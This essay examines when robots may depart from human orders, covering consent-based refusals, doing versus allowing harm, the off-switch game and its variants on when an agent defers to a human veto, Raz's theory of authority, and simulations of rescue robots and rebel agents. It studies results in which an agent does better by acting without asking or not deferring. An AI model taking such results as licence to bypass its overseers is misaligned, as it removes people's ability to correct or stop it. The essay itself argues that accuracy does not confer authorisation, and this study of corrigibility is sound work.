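The user's safety differs from other people's because of consent. A user can accept a risk to themselves, but workers near an industrial robot have no say in a risk that its operator takes for them. Under this table, Mohammed could overrule the robot if his smoke would endanger only himself, but not if it would endanger other residents.

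Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule a machine's ethical and legal refusals because they regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. The user must understand which norm it will violate and accept liability for the violation. This permission looks too broad. In one of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into handing over information or money. If the user overrules the refusal, the recipients have no more chance to consent than the workers beside the industrial robot.

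In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and the second patient's own robot is not close by. The nurse robot leaves the request and helps the second patient. Slavkovik and colleagues say that nobody should be able to overrule it, because obeying would lead to serious harm. That fits the table if the reason for refusing is danger to another person. But they also discuss refusals by a robot that has something more important to do, which seem to belong under efficiency, where a user can overrule them in an emergency. A designer who put the cardiac arrest refusal under efficiency could let the thirsty patient call the robot back.

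They also say that nobody should be able to overrule a robotic guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car. But the person in danger is the dog's user, and according to the table, users can overrule refusals that protect only themselves.

### When there is no order

The nurse robot refuses to fetch water and goes to help someone who has not asked for help. The table covers the refusal. If the first patient had not been thirsty, the robot would have had the same reason to help with the cardiac arrest, but there would have been no command for anyone to overrule. Briggs and Scheutz's tests also begin with an order, when the robot infers that a person wants it to do something.

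An engineer could have the corridor robot propose "give the visitor a dose" to itself and run the five tests on the proposal. Today's delivery robots would fail the knowledge and capacity tests. A more capable robot might pass both but still have trouble with the social-role test, which concerns what the robot owes to the person giving the order, because here nobody has given an order. If the robot could take the order-giver's role, it would be giving itself permission to act.

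Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, which covers more cases than refusing an order because no one needs to have given a command. They consider it a justified exception when a driverless taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency, and argue that the authority enforcing the speed limit should waive the penalty. But a waiver after the journey does not settle whether the taxi had permission when it started to speed.

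### Doing harm and allowing it

The robot allows a death if it drives past the visitor and the visitor dies, but causes one if it gives the visitor the wrong drug and this proves fatal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. The consequentialist view has the uncomfortable effect of removing the objection to bombing innocent civilians when this would reduce the total number of deaths in a war. It also implies that failing to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles is an outrage.

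People who think the difference between doing and allowing harm matters still have to say where it lies. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, examines several attempts, including Warren Quinn's, which relies on the contrast between action and inaction, and Jeff McMahan's account of removing barriers to harm. Giving away the antidote is hard to classify because the dose in the drawer may be the only thing that could save a future patient. A robot that gives it to the visitor does not poison that patient, but it does more than stand by, because it removes a barrier to the patient's death.

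Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, and it treats the two kinds of harm alike. If three people were poisoned and a robot had only two doses of antidote, it would break the law whatever it did. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) object that the law blurs the line between not harming people and giving them aid. They start from the medical principle of "do no harm", which gives more weight to harm that an agent causes directly. This principle would not allow a robot to kill one person to save five.

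Under that principle, a robot can still be at fault when it does nothing. In Hutler and colleagues' example, a robot assisting in surgery fails to remove a sponge from the incision, and an infection follows. They hold the robot causally responsible for the infection because removing the sponge was part of a task it had taken on. The same reasoning has an unwelcome result in the corridor, where the robot has already taken on the delivery. If it stops for the visitor and a patient upstairs dies waiting for the antidote, it has arguably caused that death, whereas if it had driven on, it would only have allowed the visitor to die. A robot told only to do no harm might therefore drive on.

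A robot that stops to help someone takes on a new task. If it announces that it has called the emergency team, a passer-by who would have knelt down to help may walk on. If the robot then resumes its delivery before anyone arrives, it leaves the visitor worse off than if it had never stopped. A hospital that lets its robots wait beside people should also decide when they may leave.

Hutler and colleagues argue that designers have to specify a robot's "sphere of responsibility", the range of harms that it must avoid or, in some cases, prevent. The range depends on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs cannot be responsible for preventing a fall upstairs, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can detect the fall. It may have to stop a small child from swallowing an object, but perhaps not stop a competent adult from taking a risk. On that view,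 Mohammed should probably get his bag if he is competent, though the robot might also have to tell the staff about signs that his depression is worsening.

When a harm falls within its sphere, the robot can sometimes meet its responsibility by handing the decision to a person. Hutler and colleagues would have trained professionals handle tasks that are too ethically complex for robots, and they want democratic institutions to decide which trade-offs robots may make. A hospital that instructs its robots to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it would have to specify whose harm counts and what a robot may give up to prevent it. For example, a rule to call for help and wait beside anyone who has collapsed lets the robot give up time but not the antidote.

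## When a robot's judgement should outrank an order

A rule to call for help and wait leaves the important choice with the hospital. Some roboticists would let a robot go further and use its own judgement when following an order would defeat the order's purpose. Suppose the nurse on the ward, who can't see the corridor, tells the delivery robot to come straight up. The robot has the collapsed visitor in view. The argument for letting it do something else has four premises:

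1. The order serves an aim.
2. The robot can see something that the nurse cannot.
3. Departing from the order would serve the aim better than obeying it.
4. There is no time to ask.

The guide dog at the kerb satisfies all four premises. The handler wants to arrive safely, the dog can see the car, stopping keeps the handler alive, and the car is a second away. The corridor case is less clear, and doubts about separate premises compound. If the robot is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and its doubts are unrelated, it can be only 66 per cent sure that all four hold.

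### Objections to the premises

An order may matter for its own sake as well as for what it achieves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents would resist being switched off, argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would not be indifferent between two histories with the same ending if it had defied a request in one of them. On this view, the robot does something bad by ignoring the nurse even if the visitor recovers and the ward never runs short. But this gives her order only some weight. She said "straight up" without knowing that a dying man was on the route, so the robot would hardly be respecting her wishes by driving past him.

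It is harder to say which aim the order serves. The nurse wants her ward restocked, while the hospital wants people in its care to survive, and giving the visitor a dose may serve the hospital's aim but set back hers. A robot that could always appeal to a wider aim could justify leaving almost any task. Guide dog trainers avoid this by settling the aim, the handler's safety, before the dog starts work. A hospital could do the same for its robots.

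One objection to the second premise is that the nurse may also know something the robot doesn't. Perhaps a patient upstairs needs both doses within ten minutes, or the visitor has fainted and a porter has gone to fetch a wheelchair. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could act disastrously if it lacked one key fact. The robot could send the nurse a picture from its camera, so that she has both sets of facts. Once she has looked, the robot no longer sees anything she doesn't, so the argument for acting alone holds only if she has no time to look.

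Critics of the third premise say the robot may judge "better" by a measure that leaves out something people care about. Its defenders can answer that people's orders leave things out too, and that a robot that has learned from many orders could correct an occasional mistake in one. Both points are right, and the research on obedience shows when each matters.

The lack of time often results from an earlier choice. A hospital that runs robots at night with nobody to answer them has made it impossible for them to ask, and it would be strange if that gave them more power. The robot also judges whether there is time, so one inclined to act will tend to conclude that there isn't. These are good reasons to have someone on call, but even then an answer takes time. A wheelchair heading towards a lorry may have a second to brake, and the visitor would still wait a minute or two for a prompt reply about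 the antidote.

### Learning what people want from their orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model that bears on the third premise. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and each time the robot chooses whether to comply. Both aim for what is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. The reward from action a in situation s is R(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists the action's features, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes, and θ records how much the person cares about each. The robot can observe the features but must infer θ from the orders.

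The person sometimes gives a poor order. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(R/β), so serious mistakes are less likely than small ones. The person almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and orders almost at random when β is very large.

A blindly obedient robot does whatever it is told. An inferring robot uses the history of orders, h, to estimate θ, and then takes the action that is best according to that estimate, whatever the latest order was. Milli and colleagues compare the two with a pair of formulas:

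- Obedience: Oₙ = P(π(h) = oₙ). This is the probability that the robot's choice in round n, π(h), matches the order, oₙ.
- Autonomy advantage: Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, π(h)) − R(sₙ, oₙ)]. This is the extra reward that the person can expect from the robot's choice compared with the order.

Whenever the robot does as it is told, the extra reward is zero, so a robot that never disobeys cannot improve on its orders.

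A robot that infers what a person wants can do better than one that always obeys, because it can use all the earlier orders. Suppose a nurse sends the robot by a quiet route for 19 nights. On the twentieth, she is tired and sends it past a room of sleeping patients, although the quiet route is just as short. The robot can infer from her earlier orders that she cares about noise and take the quiet route. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences, θ, given all the orders so far, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. As the inferring robot sees more orders, it comes to follow them only when they are the best available. Its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually largest with the most erratic people, although it learns their preferences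 more slowly because their orders are poorer evidence.

The proof assumes that the robot's list of features contains everything the person cares about. If the list includes distance but not noise, the robot mistakes the nurse's detours round the sleeping patients for errors and takes the short way, so it obeys too little. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient robot and eventually gained the full advantage. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

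They also propose a check for one kind of inferring robot, which chooses the value of θ that makes the orders it has received most likely. Such a robot should nearly always agree with the first order it gets, because a single order is usually easy to explain. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and works out whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

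This result supports the third premise more for a nurse's everyday orders than for the antidote case. The reward in the model belongs to the person who gives the orders, so the visitor and the next poisoned patient count only if the nurse cares about them. The robot would also have learned from hundreds of orders about routes and perhaps none about poisonings. The check cannot detect a missing feature that has never affected an order, and the antidote shortage could easily be such a feature.

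### Act, ask or stop

An inferring robot decides whether to follow an order it already has. In the off-switch game, the robot is instead considering an action and decides whether to let a human veto it. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth zero, but the robot is unsure what U is. In the corridor, acting would be giving the dose, waiting would be asking a pharmacist, and driving on would take the place of switching off.

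Suppose the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones. A robot that asks first will then act whenever the action would help and never when it would harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to ask as E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}, where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead. With a human who never errs, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help or might harm, even if it is highly confident of one outcome. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by asking, so its reason to defer comes from its uncertainty.

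Human error weakens that reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. It would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and she can't judge whether it is doing it. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to ask becomes:

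σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's doubt, σ², and with π′, which measures how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better. In the second term, C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. This term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. With the toddler, the first term is tiny and the second may not be, so the car should keep driving.

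*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot estimates a person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person can err, the robot will leave them in control only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible.

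*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a robot can do better by not asking a human, even when the answer is very unlikely to mislead it. Rob, a personal assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel. He believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If he asks and she answers correctly, he books only in the 90 per cent of cases where she would like the hotel. Those bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is misleading, perhaps because he misheard her or she isn't being honest with herself, he does better to book without asking.

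Neth adds that a robot can listen without deferring. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob could hear Alice's answer and then make the booking regardless of what she said. Whether that is sensible depends on his initial beliefs about what she wants. The game was attractive partly because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, but if people can mislead the robot, designers have to get its initial beliefs right instead.

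In its announcement of Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch game, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the control of advanced AI, argues for shutdown guarantees that rely on weaker assumptions. For instance, engineers might have to verify only one small module rather than the robot's whole model of what people want. The European rule that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping on command has the same advantage because it applies whatever the machine has concluded about its user.

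### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a woman's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on version 1.0 has a payoff of 3, and running new code on version 2.0 has a payoff of 5. Old code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, but new code on version 1.0 crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5.

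If the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average result of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. When it always asks, old code that would have worked on version 1.0 never runs, because the human has to refuse everything there to avoid a crash. Even a human who reasons perfectly can therefore do better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

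If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the matching pairs, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. This is a reason to send the pharmacist a full picture of the corridor along with the request for approval. But partial improvements can backfire. In some of their games, the best robot asks less often when the human is given more information or the robot is given less.

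### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game between a leader, who proposes an action, and a follower, who can obey or block it. Each action reaches the goal, harms the leader, or does neither. The leader can recognise actions that reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from those that do neither, while the follower can tell all three kinds apart.

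In the one-step tree, the leader proposes an action and the follower then obeys or blocks it, which gives six possible endings. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair below. The follower's penalty for obeying a harmful order comes from the version Hornig and Mirsky wrote for training software.

| Proposed action | Follower obeys | Follower blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
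| Harms the leader | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Anything else | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

The tree is easiest to solve from the bottom, starting with the follower. It compares its own payoffs for each kind of action and finds that it should block harmful actions and obey the others. (According to one sentence in the paper, the follower also blocks "all other actions", but under both the adjacent formula and the payoffs it obeys them.) The leader can foresee this, and so proposes an action that reaches the goal if one exists. If none exists, no proposal can yield a payoff above zero, but the follower at least prevents any harm.

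In the one-step game, a leader never mistakes a harmful action for one that reaches the goal. This leaves out the guide dog's most important case, in which the handler believes that a dangerous crossing leads to the bus stop. The longer version comes closer, because the leader may have to take several steps before the goal is within reach and can't tell which are dangerous.

Longer games can also contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps. These are groups of situations from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the group. For example, a handler on a traffic island might propose one dangerous crossing after another while the dog blocks them all. The handler stays safe but never leaves the island, and the dog earns a point for every refusal. Hornig and Mirsky argue that a leader can avoid the traps by repeatedly proposing actions that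 lead to the goal, because the follower loses points for blocking them. Perfect players reach the goal if a safe route exists.

The trap tempts the follower only because the follower gains from blocking harm. If it lost a point for obeying a harmful order and gained nothing for blocking one, it would make the same choices in the one-step tree but would have no reason to linger in dangerous places.

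Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that the world in their game never changes and that a real follower could wrongly obey a harmful order. For the hospital, a bigger limitation is that the follower can only obey or block orders, so it can't call for help or open a drawer unasked. The game also defines harm as harm to the leader. The nurse's order to come straight up doesn't endanger her, so the robot would obey it and leave the visitor on the floor.

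### How long can the robot afford to wait?

The off-switch game also assumes that asking a human takes no time or attention. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) describes a household robot that asks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would be safe but practically useless. When questions do take time and attention, even a robot whose goal is to do what people want will sometimes act without asking.

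Some invented numbers show how the balance works for the antidote. Suppose that giving the dose brings a benefit of 10 if the robot is right about the poisoning and a cost of 30 if it is wrong, and that the robot is right 90 per cent of the time. Driving on counts as zero. Acting at once is worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6

Suppose the robot asks a pharmacist who never makes a mistake. She approves the dose in the 90 per cent of cases where it would help and refuses it in the rest, so the robot avoids the harm of 30. But the visitor gets worse while the robot waits. If s is the share of the benefit that remains after the wait, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 × s, or 9s. This exceeds 6 when s is more than two-thirds, so the robot should ask unless waiting would lose more than a third of the benefit. If the benefit fell evenly to zero over ten minutes, the robot could wait up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds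 for an answer.

A real pharmacist can also be wrong. Suppose she has the same chance, e, of refusing a helpful dose as of approving a harmful one. Asking her is then worth 9s(1 − e) − 3e.

| Pharmacist's error rate | Value of asking with no delay | Share of the benefit that the wait may cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.4 | 28% |
| 10% | 7.8 | 22% |
| 20% | 6.6 | 8% |
| 25% | 6.0 | None |

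The worse a mistaken action would be, the more human error the robot should tolerate. An instant answer from the pharmacist is worth having until her error rate reaches 25 per cent, because her veto prevents a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 points and so is worth up to three. Rob's threshold was about 1.2 per cent, because an unwanted hotel booking does little damage and Alice's veto is therefore worth only half a point to him.

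In this example, wrongly refusing weakens the case for asking a supervisor more than wrongly approving does. A pharmacist who approved everything would only delay the robot, compared with letting it act alone, whereas one who refused everything would eliminate the whole value of acting. This also applies to refusals that may look cautious, such as saying no whenever the camera picture is unclear.

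Freedman and Gleave show that a bare "no" can also cause problems when there is more than one decision to make. If the only replies are "go ahead" and "switch off", a robot told to switch off may stay on because it still has other actions to propose. They suggest adding a third reply, "wait". Similarly, a pharmacist could benefit from being able to tell the robot to withhold the dose but stay with the visitor.

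The calculation is most sensitive to the robot's accuracy. Acting at once breaks even when the robot is right 75 per cent of the time. If the robot estimates its accuracy at 90 per cent but the true figure is 60, it will value acting at 6 when the real value is −6. It would also stop waiting for the pharmacist too soon, because it would overestimate its own accuracy when comparing acting alone with getting the pharmacist's help. A hospital should therefore estimate the robot's accuracy from trials, including its rate of false alarms, rather than from the robot's own confidence. The calculation also leaves out the value of the dose to a later patient, which could make acting worse still.

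### Being right and having authority

Suppose the figures are correct, asking would take too long, and the visitor recovers after the robot gives the dose. The robot may have made the best decision available, but the hospital never authorised it to make that decision. A skilled gardener may know better than her neighbour how to prune his roses, but this doesn't entitle her to prune them.

The robot also wouldn't gain the right to make decisions just because staff got used to going along with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political philosophers distinguish de facto authority, which people generally obey because many of them believe it has a right to rule, from normative authority, which actually has that right. Nurses who assumed that the hospital had approved the robot's conduct would give it only de facto authority.

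The best-known argument for linking authority to good decisions is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception. In *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. According to his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have good reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

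Raz was writing about people, but his thesis can be extended to the robot in the corridor. The nurse's authority over the robot would depend on it doing better by following her orders than by using its own judgement. When someone has collapsed where only the robot can see him, it may do better by using its own judgement, and her order to come straight up then carries less authority. If the robot were also reliably better than the staff at recognising emergencies, they would have reason to follow its lead. One lucky dose would not be enough to show that it was reliable.

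Another part of Raz's theory counts against the robot. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that Raz believes an authority's decision should replace some of the reasons it depends on, not just be weighed alongside them. A hospital that lets only staff open the drawers has presumably already weighed quick access against theft and mistakes. If the robot weighs quick access again in the corridor, it treats the rule as advice. The ask-or-act calculation doesn't give the rule even that much weight. The robot's best reply is that the hospital never considered a case like this, so its rule can't have replaced the reasons for saving the visitor. That would be persuasive if the hospital had overlooked emergencies, but not if it had discussed them and still kept the drawers locked.

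The most direct objection to Raz, summed up in Himma's title, is that being smarter than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* applies the objection to politics, arguing that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of whether a democracy is legitimate. A panel of experts might write better laws than a parliament without having any right to pass them. Other critics, whom Raz answers, say that authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, perhaps created by consent or by membership of a community. The patients who may need the antidote have some such bond with the hospital, which accepted them for treatment and has to answer to them, but they have one with the robot only through the hospital.

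Raz's defenders can reply that better judgement alone does not confer authority. *Raz's “Service Conception” of Authority* stresses that the normal justification thesis is only part of his account, which also has an independence condition. On some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. A competent patient's refusal of a drug is one of them, so a robot would not be entitled to overrule her, however accurate its record.

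The dispute remains open. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, analyses Stephen Darwall's counterexample to the thesis and Raz's reply. Star and Delmas (2011) side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's most effective criticism, but think neither account is the best starting point and propose a third. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, returns to a more radical challenge, Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. A nurse told to follow a robot's judgement faces this problem, because she would be giving up a decision she believes she should make herself.

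Even if Raz is right, the robot can't establish its authority in the corridor. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's requirement that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, partly because it is difficult to know whether the normal justification thesis is satisfied. A passer-by who sees a robot unlocking a drawer can't check its record, but the hospital can if it has run trials and knows how often the robot is right and how long its pharmacists take to answer.

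The robot's accuracy is therefore a reason for the hospital to authorise it, but is not itself authorisation. If the trials show that waiting for an answer usually does more harm than it prevents, the hospital can give the robot standing authorisation for that kind of case, provided the law and the robot's maker allow it. The robot would then have permission to stop and give the dose, even if the nurse had told it to come straight up. If the hospital considers the same figures and decides to keep the drawers locked, a robot that opens one is acting outside its mandate, even if its calculation is correct.

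## Experiments with robots that leave their task to rescue someone

A hospital that wanted trial results before letting its robots act alone would find few. Researchers have built robots that break off a task to help someone, but have tested them mostly in small arenas and simulations, often with other robots or software in place of people. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, wrote that there were still no real-world ethical robots and that he expected none for some years. He believes his own laboratory gave the first demonstration of an ethical robot, in 2014.

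### Simulating each action before choosing

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot, called A after Asimov, that crosses an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres towards a goal. The researchers treat a 60-centimetre square of floor as a virtual hole and give A its location. A second robot, H, stands in for a human. H can avoid obstacles but cannot detect the hole, and drives straight towards it.

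A has an ordinary control program, and alongside it runs what Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine. This is a simulator that contains the arena, the other robot and a copy of A's own controller. Every half second it goes through the same steps:

1. It takes the current position and heading of each robot from a camera tracking system.
2. It simulates about 30 actions that A could take next, each for ten seconds ahead, along with what H would do in that time.
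3. It scores the danger to A and to H under each action, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. It passes the scores to A's controller, which uses them to choose what to do.

The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. A's own processor was too weak to run the simulator, so it ran on a laptop connected by wifi.

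Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simpler case in which the robot has only four options and a human is walking towards the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

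If every action would leave the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision is less dangerous for the human than a fall.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H was there too, A rescued H in every run. A set off for its goal, turned to cross H's path, and came close enough that H's obstacle avoidance steered H away from the hole. A then went on to its goal.

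A stayed within its mandate when it left its task, because its builders had written the rescue into its software. The goal still counted in A's scores, but once H was in imminent danger, moving towards H counted for more. The amount it counted was the same whatever the purpose of A's errand. Nobody was waiting at the goal, so the detour harmed no one. For the corridor robot, the engine would also have to simulate a patient on another floor who might need the antidote hours later, far more than ten seconds ahead.

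The engine also assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, though a person might have seen the hole and be about to step round it. According to Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong*, a colleague of Winfield's was working on a way for the robot to call out or raise an arm first, so that the other party could stop or signal that it knew what it was doing. This would avoid some unnecessary rescues but take a second or two.

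### Two robots in danger at once

In a third set of trials, Winfield and colleagues added another stand-in for a human, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. Winfield's (2014) blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A rescued only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

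A saved neither robot in 42 per cent of runs, although it had time to save one. Winfield saw in the videos that A would start towards one robot, detect that the other was also in danger, and turn towards that one instead. Switching between them took so long that it could reach neither. The successes were partly luck, because small differences in starting positions and times sometimes meant that A detected one danger first and was well on its way before it detected the other.

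The dithering happened because the engine starts afresh every half second, with no memory of its last decision. This was useful in the two-robot trials because the engine could correct its predictions as A got closer and the real H strayed from the simulated one. But it also means that A has no record of having begun a rescue, so its decisions give no preference to finishing it.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but left it out because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whose life comes first, but a weaker one for leaving out a rule against switching, since saving either robot is better than saving neither. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had dealt with this in the novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at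 random and sticks to its choice.

The laboratory later built a second version with Nao humanoid robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the first engine evaluated every action on a grid of the space, while the second evaluated only a sample of the options. Researchers also verified the first system, after translating its scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether it affected a human or a robot. Verification can show that a robot follows its rule, but not that the rule is a good one. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) discusses the danger that someone could reverse the rule and turn the rescuer into a harmful robot.

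### Five agents sent to rescue John

A's errand had no value to anyone. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) describes a simulation in which the errand is itself a rescue, so someone may die if the robot leaves it. The simulation builds on the earlier work on rebel agents. A user sends a rescue vehicle to collect one named victim and bring them to a safe haven. On the way, the vehicle may come across other victims whom nobody has told it to collect. Each victim can only be picked up before a deadline. Some areas are hazard zones, representing dangers like fire or flooding, and the vehicle breaks a rule if it enters one.

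Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare five software agents. All five plan by breaking the rescue into a list of small tasks, such as moving, loading and unloading, but they differ in when they may change that list along the way. The utilitarian agents judge a change by its expected results, while the deontic agents, named after the branch of ethics concerned with duties, follow the rule about hazards.

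| Agent | When it collects an extra victim, v′ | Does it keep out of hazard zones? |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never | No |
| Utilitarian | U(s′) > U(s) | No |
| Deontic | Never | Yes |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Allowed(s, v′) ∧ U(s′) > U(s) | Yes |
| Dutiful | Allowed(s, v′) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v′) ∧ U(s′) > U(s) | Yes |

In these rules, s is the present state and s′ is the state after the vehicle has driven to the extra victim and loaded them. Allowed means that the extra victim is not lying in a hazard zone. The utility of a state is:

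U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

An agent earns 50 points for loading an extra victim, and a total of 100 if it also delivers them. The agents consider only victims within five cells, so a clear detour loses an agent just a few points for time, and the utility test is easy to pass.

The deontic agent compares its next move with the alternatives and swaps it for one that stays out of the hazard, if there is one. The dutiful agent also has to pass the "can still succeed" test, which means it may go to an extra victim first only if it could still reach its assigned victim in time. Suppose John is the assigned victim and has 30 units of time left. If Sheila is 5 units away and John is 20 units from her, the agent would reach him after 25 units, so it may collect her. If John is 28 units from Sheila, the agent would reach him after 33 units, so it must leave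 her. The dutiful agent may make only one extra rescue per mission.

In Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' example, John is at the upper left of the map, the vehicle starts at the lower left, and the haven is at the lower right. Two other victims, Sheila and Max, are waiting.

- The amoral agent drives straight towards John through the hazards.
- The utilitarian agent sets out the same way, turns aside through more hazards to collect Sheila, and is too late for John.
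- The deontic agent goes round the hazards. This route is longer, but it avoids the delays that hazards cause, and the agent reaches John in time.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent collects Sheila by a safe route and is also too late for John.
- The dutiful agent works out that stopping for Sheila would cost John his life, so it goes round the hazards to John. With him on board, it has room and time to collect Max.

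### What happened in 1,000 scenarios

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues then ran every agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios. Each had a grid of 20 by 20 cells, five victims, and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. Every victim had a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two people at once. A normal move took one unit. A move into a hazard cell took six units in one condition and one in the other, where entering a hazard broke the rule but caused no delay.

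| Agent | Assigned rescues completed, hazards cause delay | Assigned rescues completed, no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Relatively few | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When hazards caused delay, the deontic and dutiful agents completed more assigned rescues than the amoral agent. The amoral agent pursued only the assigned rescue, but it kept losing time in the hazards. When the delay was removed, it never failed, so the rule against hazards had helped mainly by saving the other agents time.

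The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, which is close to the 18.9 per cent of assigned victims that the deontic and dutiful agents failed to save in the condition without delays. Many of those victims were probably inside a zone that a rule kept the agents from entering. Breaking this rule harmed nobody in the simulation. A real rule about fire might protect the vehicle and the people in it, but the scores do not measure that benefit.

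Refusing some extra rescues did not reduce the total number of people saved. Without the delay, the dutiful agent rescued 1.540 victims on average, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and it also rescued the most when hazards caused delay. The utilitarian-deontic agent is freer to help but saved fewer people, probably because its calculation stops when Sheila is on board. John is usually still alive at that point, so his later death does not count against the detour, even though saving Sheila and losing John does not raise the total for the whole mission.

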